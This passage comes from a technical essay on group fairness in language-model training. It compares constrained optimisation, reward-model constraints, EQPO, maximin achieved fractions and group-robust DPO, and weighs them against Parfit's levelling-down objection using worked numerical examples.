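where the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero, and developers repeat these steps:

1. Train the model for a while with the current $\lambda$.
2. Measure the gap and subtract the cap.
3. Add the result, times a step size, to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ becomes negative, reset it to zero.

With a cap of 5 points and a step size of 0.02, a gap of 25 raises $\lambda$ to 0.4. If the gap then falls to 15, $\lambda$ rises to 0.6, and if it falls to 5, $\lambda$ stays there. The advantage over a fixed penalty is that developers choose the gap they will accept and the procedure adjusts $\lambda$ to meet it. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models* (Song, 2025) used similar constrained optimisation to train a single policy on several simulated control tasks, under a fairness constraint covering all of them.

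Levelling down can occur because a constraint on the gap can put negative weight on the score of group A, the better-served group. Apart from a constant, the objective is $(\tfrac12 - \lambda)\,s_A + (\tfrac12 + \lambda)\,s_B$, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ all the weight is on group B. If the gap is still too large, $\lambda$ keeps rising, and at $\lambda = 0.6$ the objective increases by 0.1 for every point that group A loses. Max-min training may neglect the better-served group, but it does not reward making that group's results worse, because the adversary can reduce a group's weight to zero but not below it.

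### Constraining the reward model

In RLHF, developers can apply the constraint to the reward model before they train the policy. Song found that a small language model fine-tuned with a biased reward model became biased too, which suggests correcting the reward model first. Choi and colleagues do this by adding multipliers to the usual loss on preference comparisons. For each group, they average the probability that the reward model assigns to the response the person preferred. Counting correct rankings instead would not work, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves a ranking unchanged, so the count provides no useful gradient for training.

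Their three constraints take their names from the classification literature but have different meanings here. "Demographic parity" equalises the average probability just described, so it is a form of equal performance. "Counterfactual fairness" makes the same comparison within levels of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. "Equalised odds" separates the pairs that the model ranked correctly from those it ranked wrongly, and equalises the model's average confidence within each set. A reward model could meet that condition while ranking 90% of one group's pairs correctly and 60% of another's.

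Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining violation shrinks with more training rounds and with more data from the smallest group. This guarantee, like those for group DRO, does not extend to full neural networks.

A second result limits how much fine-tuning can widen a gap. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference between groups in the probability of some outcome, such as a helpful answer, then

$$\Delta(\pi_\beta) \le \Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

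where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy trained with KL penalty $\beta$. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which the probability of any event changes by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. In the worst case one group's probability rises by that much and another's falls by the same amount, and the two changes add up to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

The bound is loose. In the earlier example, response B starts at 10% and its reward is one point higher than A's. With $\beta = 1$, the KL divergence is 0.07 and the bound allows the gap to grow by 38 percentage points. With $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence is 2.3 and the bound exceeds 100 points, so it rules out nothing.

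The bound can also fail if groups have different prompts and developers average the divergence over all prompts. Suppose a minority supplies 10% of the prompts and the policy changes only on those. If the average divergence is 0.02, the bound would limit the gap's growth to 20 points. But the divergence on the minority's prompts is 0.2, enough to lower its rate of helpful answers from 50% to about 20%. The bound is reliable only if developers measure the divergence separately for each group.

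Choi and colleagues also state a theorem that a fairer reward model yields a policy at least as fair, up to a small error. They argue that a larger difference in reward between two responses always produces a larger difference in the policy. This is true of two responses to one prompt, but not of gaps between groups, because the policy also depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives one group's favoured answers a probability of 50% and another's 10%. The second group has stronger preferences, so an unconstrained reward model gives its favoured answers a lead of 3.2 points over the alternatives, against 1 point for the first group. With $\beta = 1$, both groups then get their favoured answers 73% of the time. A constraint that sets both leads to 2 points makes the reward model more even, but the groups now get their favoured answers 88% and 45% of the time.

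The experiments leave this question open. Choi and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons labelled with people's demographics and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In the ambiguous questions, the text does not contain enough information to choose between the people it mentions, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. With the constraint on average probability, the results on these questions were:

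| Model | Bias score, original | Bias score, constrained | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 63.91% | 63.20% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 42.14% | 46.55% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 58.97% | 59.18% |

Bias fell in all three models, with little loss of accuracy. However, the reward model picked the answers, so the table does not show how a policy fine-tuned on that reward would behave. The baseline was also the original language model rather than an unconstrained reward model, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data and not the constraint. And BBQ measures stereotypes about the people in a question, not how well a model serves different groups of users.

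### Rescaling the learning signal

EQPO, a method for medical models that read scans and other images, has no cap and no multiplier. It modifies GRPO, which scores several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Dai and colleagues calculate a "temperature" for each group $g$,

$$T_g = \sqrt{N_g}\;\bar r_g,$$

where $N_g$ is the number of the group's examples and $\bar r_g$ is its average reward. They compute a similar number for each medical dataset, divide every response's learning signal by both, and rescale the batch so that the overall size of the signal stays the same. Small groups and groups with low rewards therefore have more influence on the model. If patients' demographics are missing, the method forms groups by clustering questions with similar patterns of reward.

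Suppose one group outnumbers another 100 to 1. Under plain GRPO the minority supplies 1 in 101 examples and about 1% of the learning signal. EQPO divides each group's signal by the square root of its size, so if both groups have the same accuracy, the minority's share becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{1}}{\sqrt{1} + \sqrt{100}} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%.$$

Dividing by the full group size would raise the share to 50%, but Dai and colleagues found that this made training unstable.

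EQPO provably ends with less variation in accuracy between groups than GRPO if all groups start with roughly equal accuracy and a larger share of the signal brings a larger improvement. The assumption about starting accuracy is strong for a method meant to repair existing gaps. If the minority starts at 40% accuracy and the majority at 80%, the formula helps the minority even more, raising its share of the signal to 17%. But if the minority starts at 80% and the majority at 40%, the minority's share is still 4.8%, nearly five times what GRPO would give it, and the gap may widen. EQPO would not give the minority less weight than GRPO does until the minority's accuracy was ten times the majority's.

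GRPO learns nothing from questions that the model always gets wrong, and EQPO does not fix this, because dividing a zero signal by a small temperature still gives zero. EQPO can amplify the signal only from a minority group's questions that the model sometimes gets right. Its weights are never negative, so it does not reward lowering anyone's score. In tests on one medical model, it reduced the largest gap between patient groups by 43% on a combined measure of precision and recall.

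### Parfit's objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) named the levelling-down objection in *Equality or Priority?*. The objection is to the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. If that view is right, removing inequality is an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. The view therefore implies that blinding everyone who can see would be better in one way, because it would remove the inequality between the sighted and the blind, even though it would help nobody. Many people find this implication impossible to believe.

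A natural answer is that equality is only one value among several. Parfit calls people who care about both equality and total benefit pluralist egalitarians, and compares three outcomes: everyone at 150, half at 199 and half at 200, or half at 101 and half at 200. Most pluralists would rank the second outcome highest and the third lowest. An average with a variance penalty gives the same ranking when the penalty's weight $c$ is between 0.0002 and 198, so it is a reasonable formal version of their view.

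Pluralists can therefore say that blinding the sighted would be terrible overall. Parfit replies that this misses the point, because the objection is that there is nothing good about levelling down. Parfit (2012) adds that we should also judge a moral theory by which facts it counts as making an outcome better, even when other facts outweigh them. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. They disagree about whether an outcome can be better in any respect if it is better for no one.

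Two other views avoid the problem. According to what Parfit calls the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, and comparisons with other people are irrelevant. In his analogy, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but not because others are lower down. Max-min is an extreme form of this view, and the power mean is a milder one. The second view is that inequality is unjust only when someone is responsible for it. Its supporters can demand equality from a developer, who decides how to train the model, and still hold that the only reason to close a gap is to help the group that is behind.

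### Levelling down in machine learning

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness methods for classifiers often level down in practice. Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can first flag more of the Black patients about whom the system is unsure, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. When further false alarms become unacceptable and a gap remains, the developers could close it by no longer flagging some white patients. The two groups' recall would be equal, but more cancers would go undetected and no Black patient would be better off.

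Levelling down can happen without anyone intending it. A requirement of equal recall does not specify the level, so developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets it. Changing the predictions that the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. Equalizing recall with the smallest loss of accuracy therefore means raising one group's recall and lowering the other's.

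Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap narrowed because the disadvantaged group's results improved and the advantaged group's declined. They concede that this alone does not prove levelling down, since the decline may have been necessary for the improvement. They also cite stronger evidence from computer vision, where Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods reduced average recall for every group. Reporting only the gap hides such losses, so developers should also publish each group's score.

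Similar problems can arise in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce the differences between the groups who see certain ads and the groups eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the measured differences but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's targets did not require total views to stay the same.

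One remedy is to add a minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a lowest acceptable rate for every group, such as a minimum recall, and raising the groups that fall short. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a separate baseline for each group and says that this makes levelling down impossible. That claim is too strong, because the baselines only prevent levelling down below them. If the baselines are (60, 50), an equal outcome of (62, 62) satisfies them, and the balanced criterion still ranks it above (75, 68), which is better for both groups.

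### Competition and status

The best case for accepting lower scores comes from what the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call positional goods, whose value depends on having more than other people. They argue, in the abstract reproduced in *More on Positional Goods* (2004), that levelling these goods down can make the worse off better off in other ways, and that fair competition may also justify it. Suppose two groups use a model to write applications for the same ten jobs. If the model writes better applications for one group, the other group's chances fall, even if its own applications are as good as before. Making the applications equally good would then help the other group, so Parfit's objection would not apply.

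*Priority and Position* disputes how far this argument applies and concludes that positional goods give no robust reason to level down. Many of these goods are also useful apart from the competition. Education helps people compete for jobs, but it also makes them more productive, and Brighouse and Swift acknowledge that people can lose a competition and still be better off overall. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* adds that the worse off may gain more if a society removes the competition or increases the supply of what people are competing for. Neither is possible with status, which is a person's standing relative to others, so the case for equality is stronger for status.

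Status could matter for a language model used in public services. If the model works noticeably worse in one language, its speakers may reasonably feel like second-class citizens, even if the service is better than before. But making the model worse for everyone else may not remove the insult. Mittelstadt and colleagues recall that the city of Jackson, Mississippi, responded to a desegregation order by closing its public swimming pools. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but the closure expressed contempt for the Black residents who had sought to use them.

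They accept levelling down in some cases, such as to remove an entrenched advantage in the competition for scarce resources, or as a temporary protest. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian people saw this as support. These exceptions do not cover most uses of a language model. A correct diagnosis or clear explanation for one user takes nothing away from another, so balance needs another defence in those cases.

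### Seeking balance among efficient models

To pursue balance without needlessly lowering any group's performance, developers can choose the most balanced model on the Pareto frontier. They would then choose (70, 60) over (65, 55), even though the gap between groups is the same.

In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) show why the restriction is needed. They trained a simple classifier on employment data for men and women and gradually increased a fairness penalty. In all three samples, the models moved well away from the frontier.

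Their alternative, BADR, is a bilevel method, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another:

$$\min_{q}\ \text{Unfairness}(\theta_q) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_q \ \text{minimises} \ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The inner problem trains a model on a weighted average of the group losses. The outer problem searches for the weights $q_g$ whose model is the least unfair, by whatever measure the developer chooses. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, which excludes the negative weights that can appear with a multiplier. To avoid training a new model for every set of weights, the algorithm repeats three small updates:

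1. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.
2. Update an estimate of how changes in the weights would affect the trained model's unfairness.
3. Move the weights in the direction that reduces unfairness, then correct them so that none is negative and they sum to one.

Tanji and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches weights that small changes can't improve, though better weights may exist elsewhere. On tabular datasets, the algorithm improved the chosen fairness measure compared with other efficient methods.

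With this restriction, balance is no longer guaranteed. If training can give both groups their best possible scores at once, and these are 90 and 60, then (90, 60) is the only efficient outcome and the 30-point gap remains. When raising one group's score requires lowering the other's, an efficient choice can still lower one group's score by far more than it raises the other's, as with max-min.

The efficiency guarantee also does not extend to language models. It assumes that each group's loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Regularised logistic regression meets this condition, but neural networks do not. Without it, a weighted average may never select the balanced model. In the earlier example with scores of (90, 30), (55, 55) and (30, 90), BADR would therefore produce a model with a gap of 60 points.

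## Uniform improvement over a reference policy

The max-min and balanced criteria compare the scores that groups end up with, while the uniform improvement criterion compares their relative improvement since fine-tuning began. "Relative" could mean relative to a group's starting score or to the improvement that was possible for it, and the two definitions can lead to different models.

### Four measures of improvement

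Let $s_g$ be the score of group $g$ under the new model, $s_g^{\text{ref}}$ its score under the reference policy, and $s_g^*$ the highest score that any model within reach of training would give it. There are four common ways to measure how well the group has done:

- The absolute gain is $s_g - s_g^{\text{ref}}$.
- The ratio to the reference score is $s_g / s_g^{\text{ref}}$.
- The achieved fraction is $\rho_g = (s_g - s_g^{\text{ref}})/(s_g^* - s_g^{\text{ref}})$, the group's gain divided by the largest gain it could have had.
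- Regret is $s_g^* - s_g$, the distance left to the group's best score.

The achieved fraction is a group's absolute gain divided by its headroom. Absolute gain and regret add up to the headroom, so the achieved fraction also equals one minus the ratio of regret to headroom.

Suppose the reference policy scores 70 for group A and 40 for group B, and the best possible scores are 74 for A and 80 for B. Training can produce model X with scores (73, 43), model Y with (72, 60), or model Z with (64, 72). The table gives each measure for A and then B. The last column shows which model is best for whichever group does worse on that measure.

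| Measure | X (73, 43) | Y (72, 60) | Z (64, 72) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain, in points | 3, 3 | 2, 20 | −6, 32 | X |
| Accuracy gained, relative to reference accuracy | 4%, 8% | 3%, 50% | −9%, 80% | X |
| Errors removed, relative to reference errors | 10%, 5% | 7%, 33% | −20%, 53% | Y |
| Achieved fraction | 75%, 8% | 50%, 50% | −150%, 80% | Y |
| Regret, in points | 1, 37 | 2, 20 | 10, 8 | Z |

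Absolute gain favours X because A can gain at most 4 points, and B's much larger headroom does not count. Regret favours Z because B has so much to gain that reducing its regret takes priority, even though A ends up 6 points below where it started.

### Why ratios depend on the unit

The two ratio rows in the table describe the same three models but lead to different choices, because accuracy ratios and error ratios can differ in which group they show improving more. Nothing about the models determines which ratio is right. Suppose one group goes from 80% to 90% correct and another from 40% to 50%. The second group has the larger relative gain in accuracy, 25% against 12.5%. But the first has the larger relative drop in errors, because its error rate halved from 20% to 10% while the second group's fell by only a sixth, from 60% to 50%.

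The achieved fraction is the same whether we measure scores or errors. If the best possible scores are 95% and 60%, the first group has gained 10 of a possible 15 points, or 67%, and the second 10 of a possible 20, or 50%. Measured in errors, these gains become reductions of the same size, so the fractions don't change. More generally, replacing a score $s$ with $as + b$ leaves the fraction unchanged, because $b$ cancels when we subtract one score from another and $a$ cancels when we divide.

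This also solves MaxMin-RLHF's problem that its reward models lack a shared zero point, because adding a constant to a group's rewards does not change its achieved fraction.

The cancellation works only for straight-line changes of scale. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts text, is the exponential of its average loss. If a group's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and its best possible loss is 2.0, the group has achieved 50% of the possible reduction in loss. Its perplexity has fallen from 20.1 to 12.2, and the best possible value is 7.4, so it has achieved 62% of the possible reduction in perplexity. Developers still have to decide which of the two measures matters.

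### The maximin form and bargaining

Han and colleagues turn the achieved fraction into a training objective by maximising its lowest value across groups:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{g}\ \rho_g(\theta).$$

This criterion is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a 1975 rule for dividing the gains from a bargain. In a bargaining problem, each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail, and an ideal point, which is the most it could get if the others gave way. Here the parties are the groups, the disagreement point is their scores under the reference policy, and the ideal point consists of each group's best score. On a plot of two groups' scores, the solution is the farthest reachable point along the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. Every point on that line gives both groups the same fraction of their possible gain over the reference policy.

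The objective does not require the two fractions to be equal, but they are equal at the optimum if the Pareto frontier has no breaks. Group A has the higher fraction at one end of the frontier, where its score is best, and group B has the higher fraction at the other end, so the fractions must be equal somewhere in between. That point also has the highest minimum, because a model with a higher minimum would be better for both groups, and no model can be better for both groups than one on the frontier. Han and colleagues prove that the frontier has no breaks when the loss is convex and the set of permitted parameters is convex and bounded. Neural networks do not meet these conditions. If training could produce only X and Z from the table, no model would have equal fractions, and X would be the maximin solution.

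With three or more groups, equality may be wasteful even under those conditions. Suppose two groups compete with each other and can both reach 60%, while a third could reach 90% without lowering their results. Strict uniformity would hold the third group at 60%. Han and colleagues instead break ties by comparing the second-lowest fraction, then the third-lowest, and so on, as max-min can, which selects (60%, 60%, 90%). Their version is therefore closer to max-min than the word "uniform" suggests, because groups end up equal only where they compete.

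### The no-harm result

The reference policy has an achieved fraction of zero for every group, so the highest possible minimum is at least zero, and the model that reaches it leaves no group below its reference score:

$$\max_\theta \min_g \rho_g(\theta) \;\ge\; \min_g \frac{s_g^{\text{ref}} - s_g^{\text{ref}}}{s_g^* - s_g^{\text{ref}}} = 0.$$

The same argument works for absolute gain and for ratios, since the reference policy has an absolute gain of zero and a ratio of one for every group. It fails for regret because the reference policy's regret for each group is that group's headroom, and headrooms can differ. They are 4 and 40 points in the example, so a model can lower the highest regret from 40 to 10 and still harm group A. Han and colleagues found cases of this in US census data.

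The proof assumes that training could return the reference policy. Fine-tuning normally meets this condition, because leaving the parameters unchanged returns the reference. The condition can fail when developers train a smaller model to replace the reference, but the guarantee still holds if some version of the smaller model would be better than the reference for every group.

The proof also covers only the optimum, and training may stop before reaching it. Suppose the optimum has fractions of (50%, 50%). Early updates may follow what the groups' data have in common, which may help one group and hurt the other. A run that stops at (30%, −10%) has raised the average but broken the guarantee. Limited data can have the same effect, since the optimum on the training sample may give a group a negative fraction on new examples. Developers can guard against both problems by testing each group on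 held-out data and using the reference policy instead if any group does worse than under it, though the test may miss small losses.

The guarantee applies only to each group's average, so some members can still do worse than under the reference policy. If half a group gains 10 points and the other half loses 8, the group's average rises by 1 point.

### Training towards equal fractions

The achieved fraction depends on each group's best score, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues estimate it by training a separate model for each group. For nonlinear models, the procedure is:

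1. Measure each group's loss under the reference policy, and keep these numbers fixed.
2. Train one model on each group alone and record the loss it reaches. This is the estimate of the group's best.
3. Train the shared model in the ordinary way for a while.
4. Compute each group's achieved fraction, multiply its weight by $e^{-\eta \rho_g}$, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
5. Update the shared model using these weights, and repeat from step 4.

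Step 4 is the group DRO update with the group's shortfall, $1-\rho_g$, in place of its loss. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, two groups that start with equal weights and have fractions $\rho_g$ of 50% and 10% get new weights of 0.40 and 0.60.

To optimise the objective directly, step 5 should divide each group's loss by its headroom, because the weights apply to fractions of headroom. If the headrooms are 4 and 40 points, one point is 25% of group A's headroom and 2.5% of group B's. With weights of 0.40 and 0.60, a point for A then counts 6.7 times as much as a point for B, although B is behind.

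Step 2 adds the most compute, since ten groups require ten extra training runs, though each run uses only one group's data. It can also underestimate the score a small group could reach, which hurts that group. For example, a model trained only on the small group's data may reach 60% when adding the other groups' data would have raised it to 80%. If the reference score is 40% and the shared model also reaches 60%, the group's fraction appears to be 100% when it is really 50%, so training gives the group less weight.

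*Multi-Task GRPO* describes a cheaper measure that needs no best scores. There, Ramesh and colleagues first tried setting the weights by reward alone. Nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst, and Countdown, one of the three kinds of puzzle, received almost no weight after the early steps. They therefore set the weights using

$$I_k + \lambda J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the task's reward, penalised for moving away from the reference policy, and $I_k$ is the change in the task's GRPO objective from one training step to the next. Tasks for which this sum is low gain weight. A large $\lambda$ brings the method close to max-min, and a small one favours even progress across tasks. But $I_k$ compares the model with its own previous version. It does not show whether a task is above or below where fine-tuning began, so the no-harm proof does not apply.

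### Groups with little to gain

The achieved fraction becomes unreliable when a group's headroom is small. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance can move a measured gain by about two points. For a group with 40 points of headroom, that changes the fraction by 5 percentage points. For a group with 1 point of headroom and a true fraction of 50%, the measured value could be from −150% to 250%. At −150%, a single update with a step size of 1 would raise the group's weight about seven times as much as the true value would.

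Han and colleagues' error bound has the same weakness. With enough data, the lowest fraction under the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most

$$\frac{C}{\Delta}\,\max_g r_g,$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest headroom of any group, $C$ is a constant, and $r_g$ is the error in estimating the losses of group $g$, which typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of its sample size. Halving the smallest headroom doubles the bound, and it takes four times as much data to bring it back down. If a group has no headroom at all, the fraction is zero divided by zero, so the theory excludes such groups.

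Even with perfect measurements, a group with little to gain can limit the gains of other groups. Suppose training in the earlier example could also produce a model with scores (71, 66). Compared with Y, this model scores one point lower for group A and six points higher for B. The criterion rejects it because A's fraction would drop from 50% to 25%. Developers could avoid this by leaving groups with little to gain out of the minimum and requiring only that they do not fall below the reference. Setting the cutoff would take judgment, but that seems better than letting a difference of less than a point in one group determine how much of a possible 40-point gain another group receives.

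### Earlier versions: regret and excess loss

Two earlier methods also adjust for what each group could achieve. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) came first, and used regret to stop group DRO from concentrating on groups with a high loss that no model can reduce. In the paper's example, one group's outcome is always 0.1, and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict the same number for both groups, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

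| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO selects 0.6, which lowers the random group's loss by 0.03 and raises the other group's by 0.21. But at least 0.25 of the random group's loss is noise that no prediction could remove. Minimax regret subtracts each group's lowest achievable loss, which removes this noise from the comparison, and selects 0.3.

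Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimax regret does worse than group DRO. Three models have losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) for the two groups, using 0.01 for the small constant in their example. The models' highest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret picks the second model. Compared with the third, that model lowers the first group's loss by 0.01 but raises the second group's by 0.5. Group DRO picks the third model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Maximizing the lowest achieved fraction would also pick the third model if the reference policy had a loss of 1 for both groups, since the lowest fraction is 17% under the second model and 49% under the third.

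Their algorithm, which resembles the one Han and colleagues later used, finds the best model for each group, then alternates between raising the weights of groups with high regret and solving the reweighted training problem. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of groups. They also propose dividing each group's regret by a constant that reflects how hard it is to estimate that group's loss from the training data. This does not provide a no-harm guarantee, because the constant does not depend on how much the group could gain.

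A method for choosing pretraining data brought a similar idea to language models. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, had to decide how much of each kind of text, such as Wikipedia, computer code and web pages, a model should train on. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using its excess loss in each domain, which is its loss minus the reference model's. Record the average weight of each domain over the run.
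3. Train the large model on a mixture with those weights.

Excess loss is absolute gain with the sign reversed, but here it works more like regret. The reference model has finished training and the second model has not, so the reference loss approximates what a model of that size can achieve. If text is unpredictable, both models have a high loss and the excess is small. Xie and colleagues also replace any negative excess on an individual token (a word or piece of a word) with zero, so doing better than the reference on one token doesn't offset doing worse on another.

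Training the two small models, with 280 million parameters each, took 8% of the compute needed to train the large model, with 8 billion. On the Pile, which has 22 domains, the share of one source of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of arXiv papers fell from 11% to 0.4%. The large model still had lower perplexity in every domain than one trained on the default mixture, and its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that training on text in between helps the model with other text too.

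This result is encouraging for uniform improvement because the reweighting harmed none of the domains it seemed to sacrifice. However, this was an observation, not a guarantee. The weights also depended on the size of the small model. When that model had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, most of the extra weight went to a different collection of web text.

### What group-robust DPO measures

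Group-robust DPO measures improvement over the reference policy, although Ramesh and colleagues present it as a max-min method. Every group's DPO loss starts at $\log 2$, so a group's absolute gain is $\log 2$ minus its current loss, and minimising the highest loss is the same as maximising the smallest gain. The no-harm argument also applies here, so at the optimum no group's loss exceeds $\log 2$.

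If a group's average loss is at most $\log 2$, training has on average moved the model towards the responses the group prefers, or at least not away from them. To see why, let the margin $m = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The loss on a comparison is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which equals $\log 2$ when $m$ is zero. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the group's average loss is at least as large as the loss at its average margin, $\bar m$. So if the average loss is at most $\log 2$, $\bar m$ cannot be negative.

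Improving a group's average loss over the reference policy is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Suppose training shifts nine of a group's ten comparisons slightly the wrong way, with $\beta m = -0.1$, and one strongly the right way, with $\beta m = 3$. The average loss falls to 0.675, which counts as an improvement, but the model has become worse on 90% of the comparisons. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses in each comparison. It falls even if both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability shrinks by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

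The DPO loss is linked even more loosely to reward. The reward implied by the policy, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, matches the reward behind people's choices only under ideal conditions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that this match holds for a tabular policy, which can set the probability of each response separately. A policy with shared parameters can express only some reward functions. A lower DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the group would give a higher reward to the model's own responses.

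Groups that start at the same loss can also differ in how far their loss can fall. The lowest possible loss is zero for a unanimous group and 0.611 for one that splits 70:30. Suppose their losses are now 0.50 and 0.62. Group-robust DPO gives the divided group more weight because its loss is higher, even though it has achieved 89% of its possible reduction and the unanimous group only 28%. Replacing the loss with this percentage would shift weight to the unanimous group, but developers would first have to estimate each group's lowest possible loss.

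Groups with equal DPO losses can still be served unequally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that where the reference policy prefers the rejected response, training must first overcome that preference. In an example with two groups and one comparison each, the reference policy gives the first group's preferred response even odds against the alternative, and the second group's odds of one to nine. If $m$ is 3 for both, their DPO losses are identical, but the trained policy chooses the first group's preferred response 95% of the time and the second group's 69% of the time.

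### Improvement for every user

All of these measures average over a group, and all but DPO's require a numerical score. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) aims for a guarantee that requires neither averaging nor numerical scores. Each user ranks a set of outputs, and a new policy counts as an improvement for that user only if its expected reward is at least as high as the reference policy's under *every* reward function that agrees with the ranking. This condition, called stochastic dominance, is equivalent to requiring that, for every $k$, the chance of getting one of the user's top $k$ outputs does not fall.

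Training may move the policy's probability from one output to another if every user ranks the second at least as high as the first. Suppose one user ranks three outputs A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. Moving probability from C to A or B helps both users, but moving it between A and B harms one of them. To decide where the probability goes, the method takes the users in random order and gives each user's favourite the probability of outputs that all users rank below it. It then trains the policy towards the resulting distribution with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

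Farajzadeh and colleagues tested this in Point Bot, a simulation in which a policy steers a robot across a flat surface to a goal. Two simulated rankers preferred short routes, but only one cared about avoiding certain grey regions. The initial policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both rankers' preferences. One comparison method trained on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards, which a developer would not normally know. The other, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), learned from preferences between pairs of routes.

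| Change from the initial policy | True rewards | SPO | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, ranker 1 | +0.84 | +1.80 | +0.62 |
| Reward, ranker 2 | −0.40 | −0.22 | +0.44 |
| Reward, equal mixture of both | +0.55 | +1.77 | +1.09 |
| Samples matched with a worse one, ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Samples matched with a worse one, ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate, ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
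| Win rate, ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

Rewards are in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. For the "matched" rows, Farajzadeh and colleagues took 100 routes from each policy and counted how many of the new policy's routes they could pair with an initial route that the ranker ranked lower, using each route once. A result of 100% means the new policy dominates the initial one on those samples.

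Only the stochastic dominance method improved the result for both rankers. It also kept a variety of routes, while training on the true rewards ended up producing only one kind. However, its gain on the equal mixture was smaller than SPO's, at 1.09 against 1.77, and the two rankers did not gain equally. The method applies the no-harm condition to individuals, aiming to leave nobody worse off, and does not try to make improvement uniform.

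This was one toy environment with two rankers, and the method may be hard to extend. If ten users ranked outputs independently and at random, they would all agree on the order of a given pair only one time in 512, which would leave very few permitted changes. Real users agree far more often, especially that wrong or incoherent answers are bad. For language models, the method might remove answers that nobody wants without changing how the reference policy handles real disagreements.

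### When the reference is biased

The main objection to measuring improvement from a reference policy is that the reference may already treat some groups badly. A group that starts low would then need to improve only slightly to count as fairly treated. This worry is realistic because two of the five countries in the survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues were behind before preference training.

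How serious the problem is depends on the measure. Rearranging the definition of the achieved fraction gives

$$s_g = (1-\rho_g)\,s_g^{\text{ref}} + \rho_g\,s_g^*.$$

If every group achieves 50% of its possible improvement over the reference policy, half of the initial gap between groups remains. At 90%, a tenth remains. Equal absolute gains would preserve the gap, and equal percentage gains would widen it, because 10% of a high score is more than 10% of a low one.

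To compare the options, suppose the reference policy scores 80 for group A and 30 for group B. The best possible scores are 90 for A and 80 for B, and the two groups' scores add up to 140 at every point on the frontier.

| What training maximises | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest absolute gain, or smallest ratio | 90 | 50 |
| Smallest achieved fraction | 85 | 55 |
| Smallest achieved fraction, if B had started at 50 | 82.5 | 57.5 |
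| Smallest achieved fraction, measured from a score of 25 for both | 73.75 | 66.25 |
| The same, with neither group allowed below the reference | 80 | 60 |
| Regret (highest regret as low as possible) | 75 | 65 |

The objection is strong against absolute gains and ratios, which give A the best performance it could have. It is weaker against the achieved fraction, under which B gains 25 points and A gains 5. But the reference policy's bias still hurts B, which would have ended up 2.5 points higher if the policy had treated it better.

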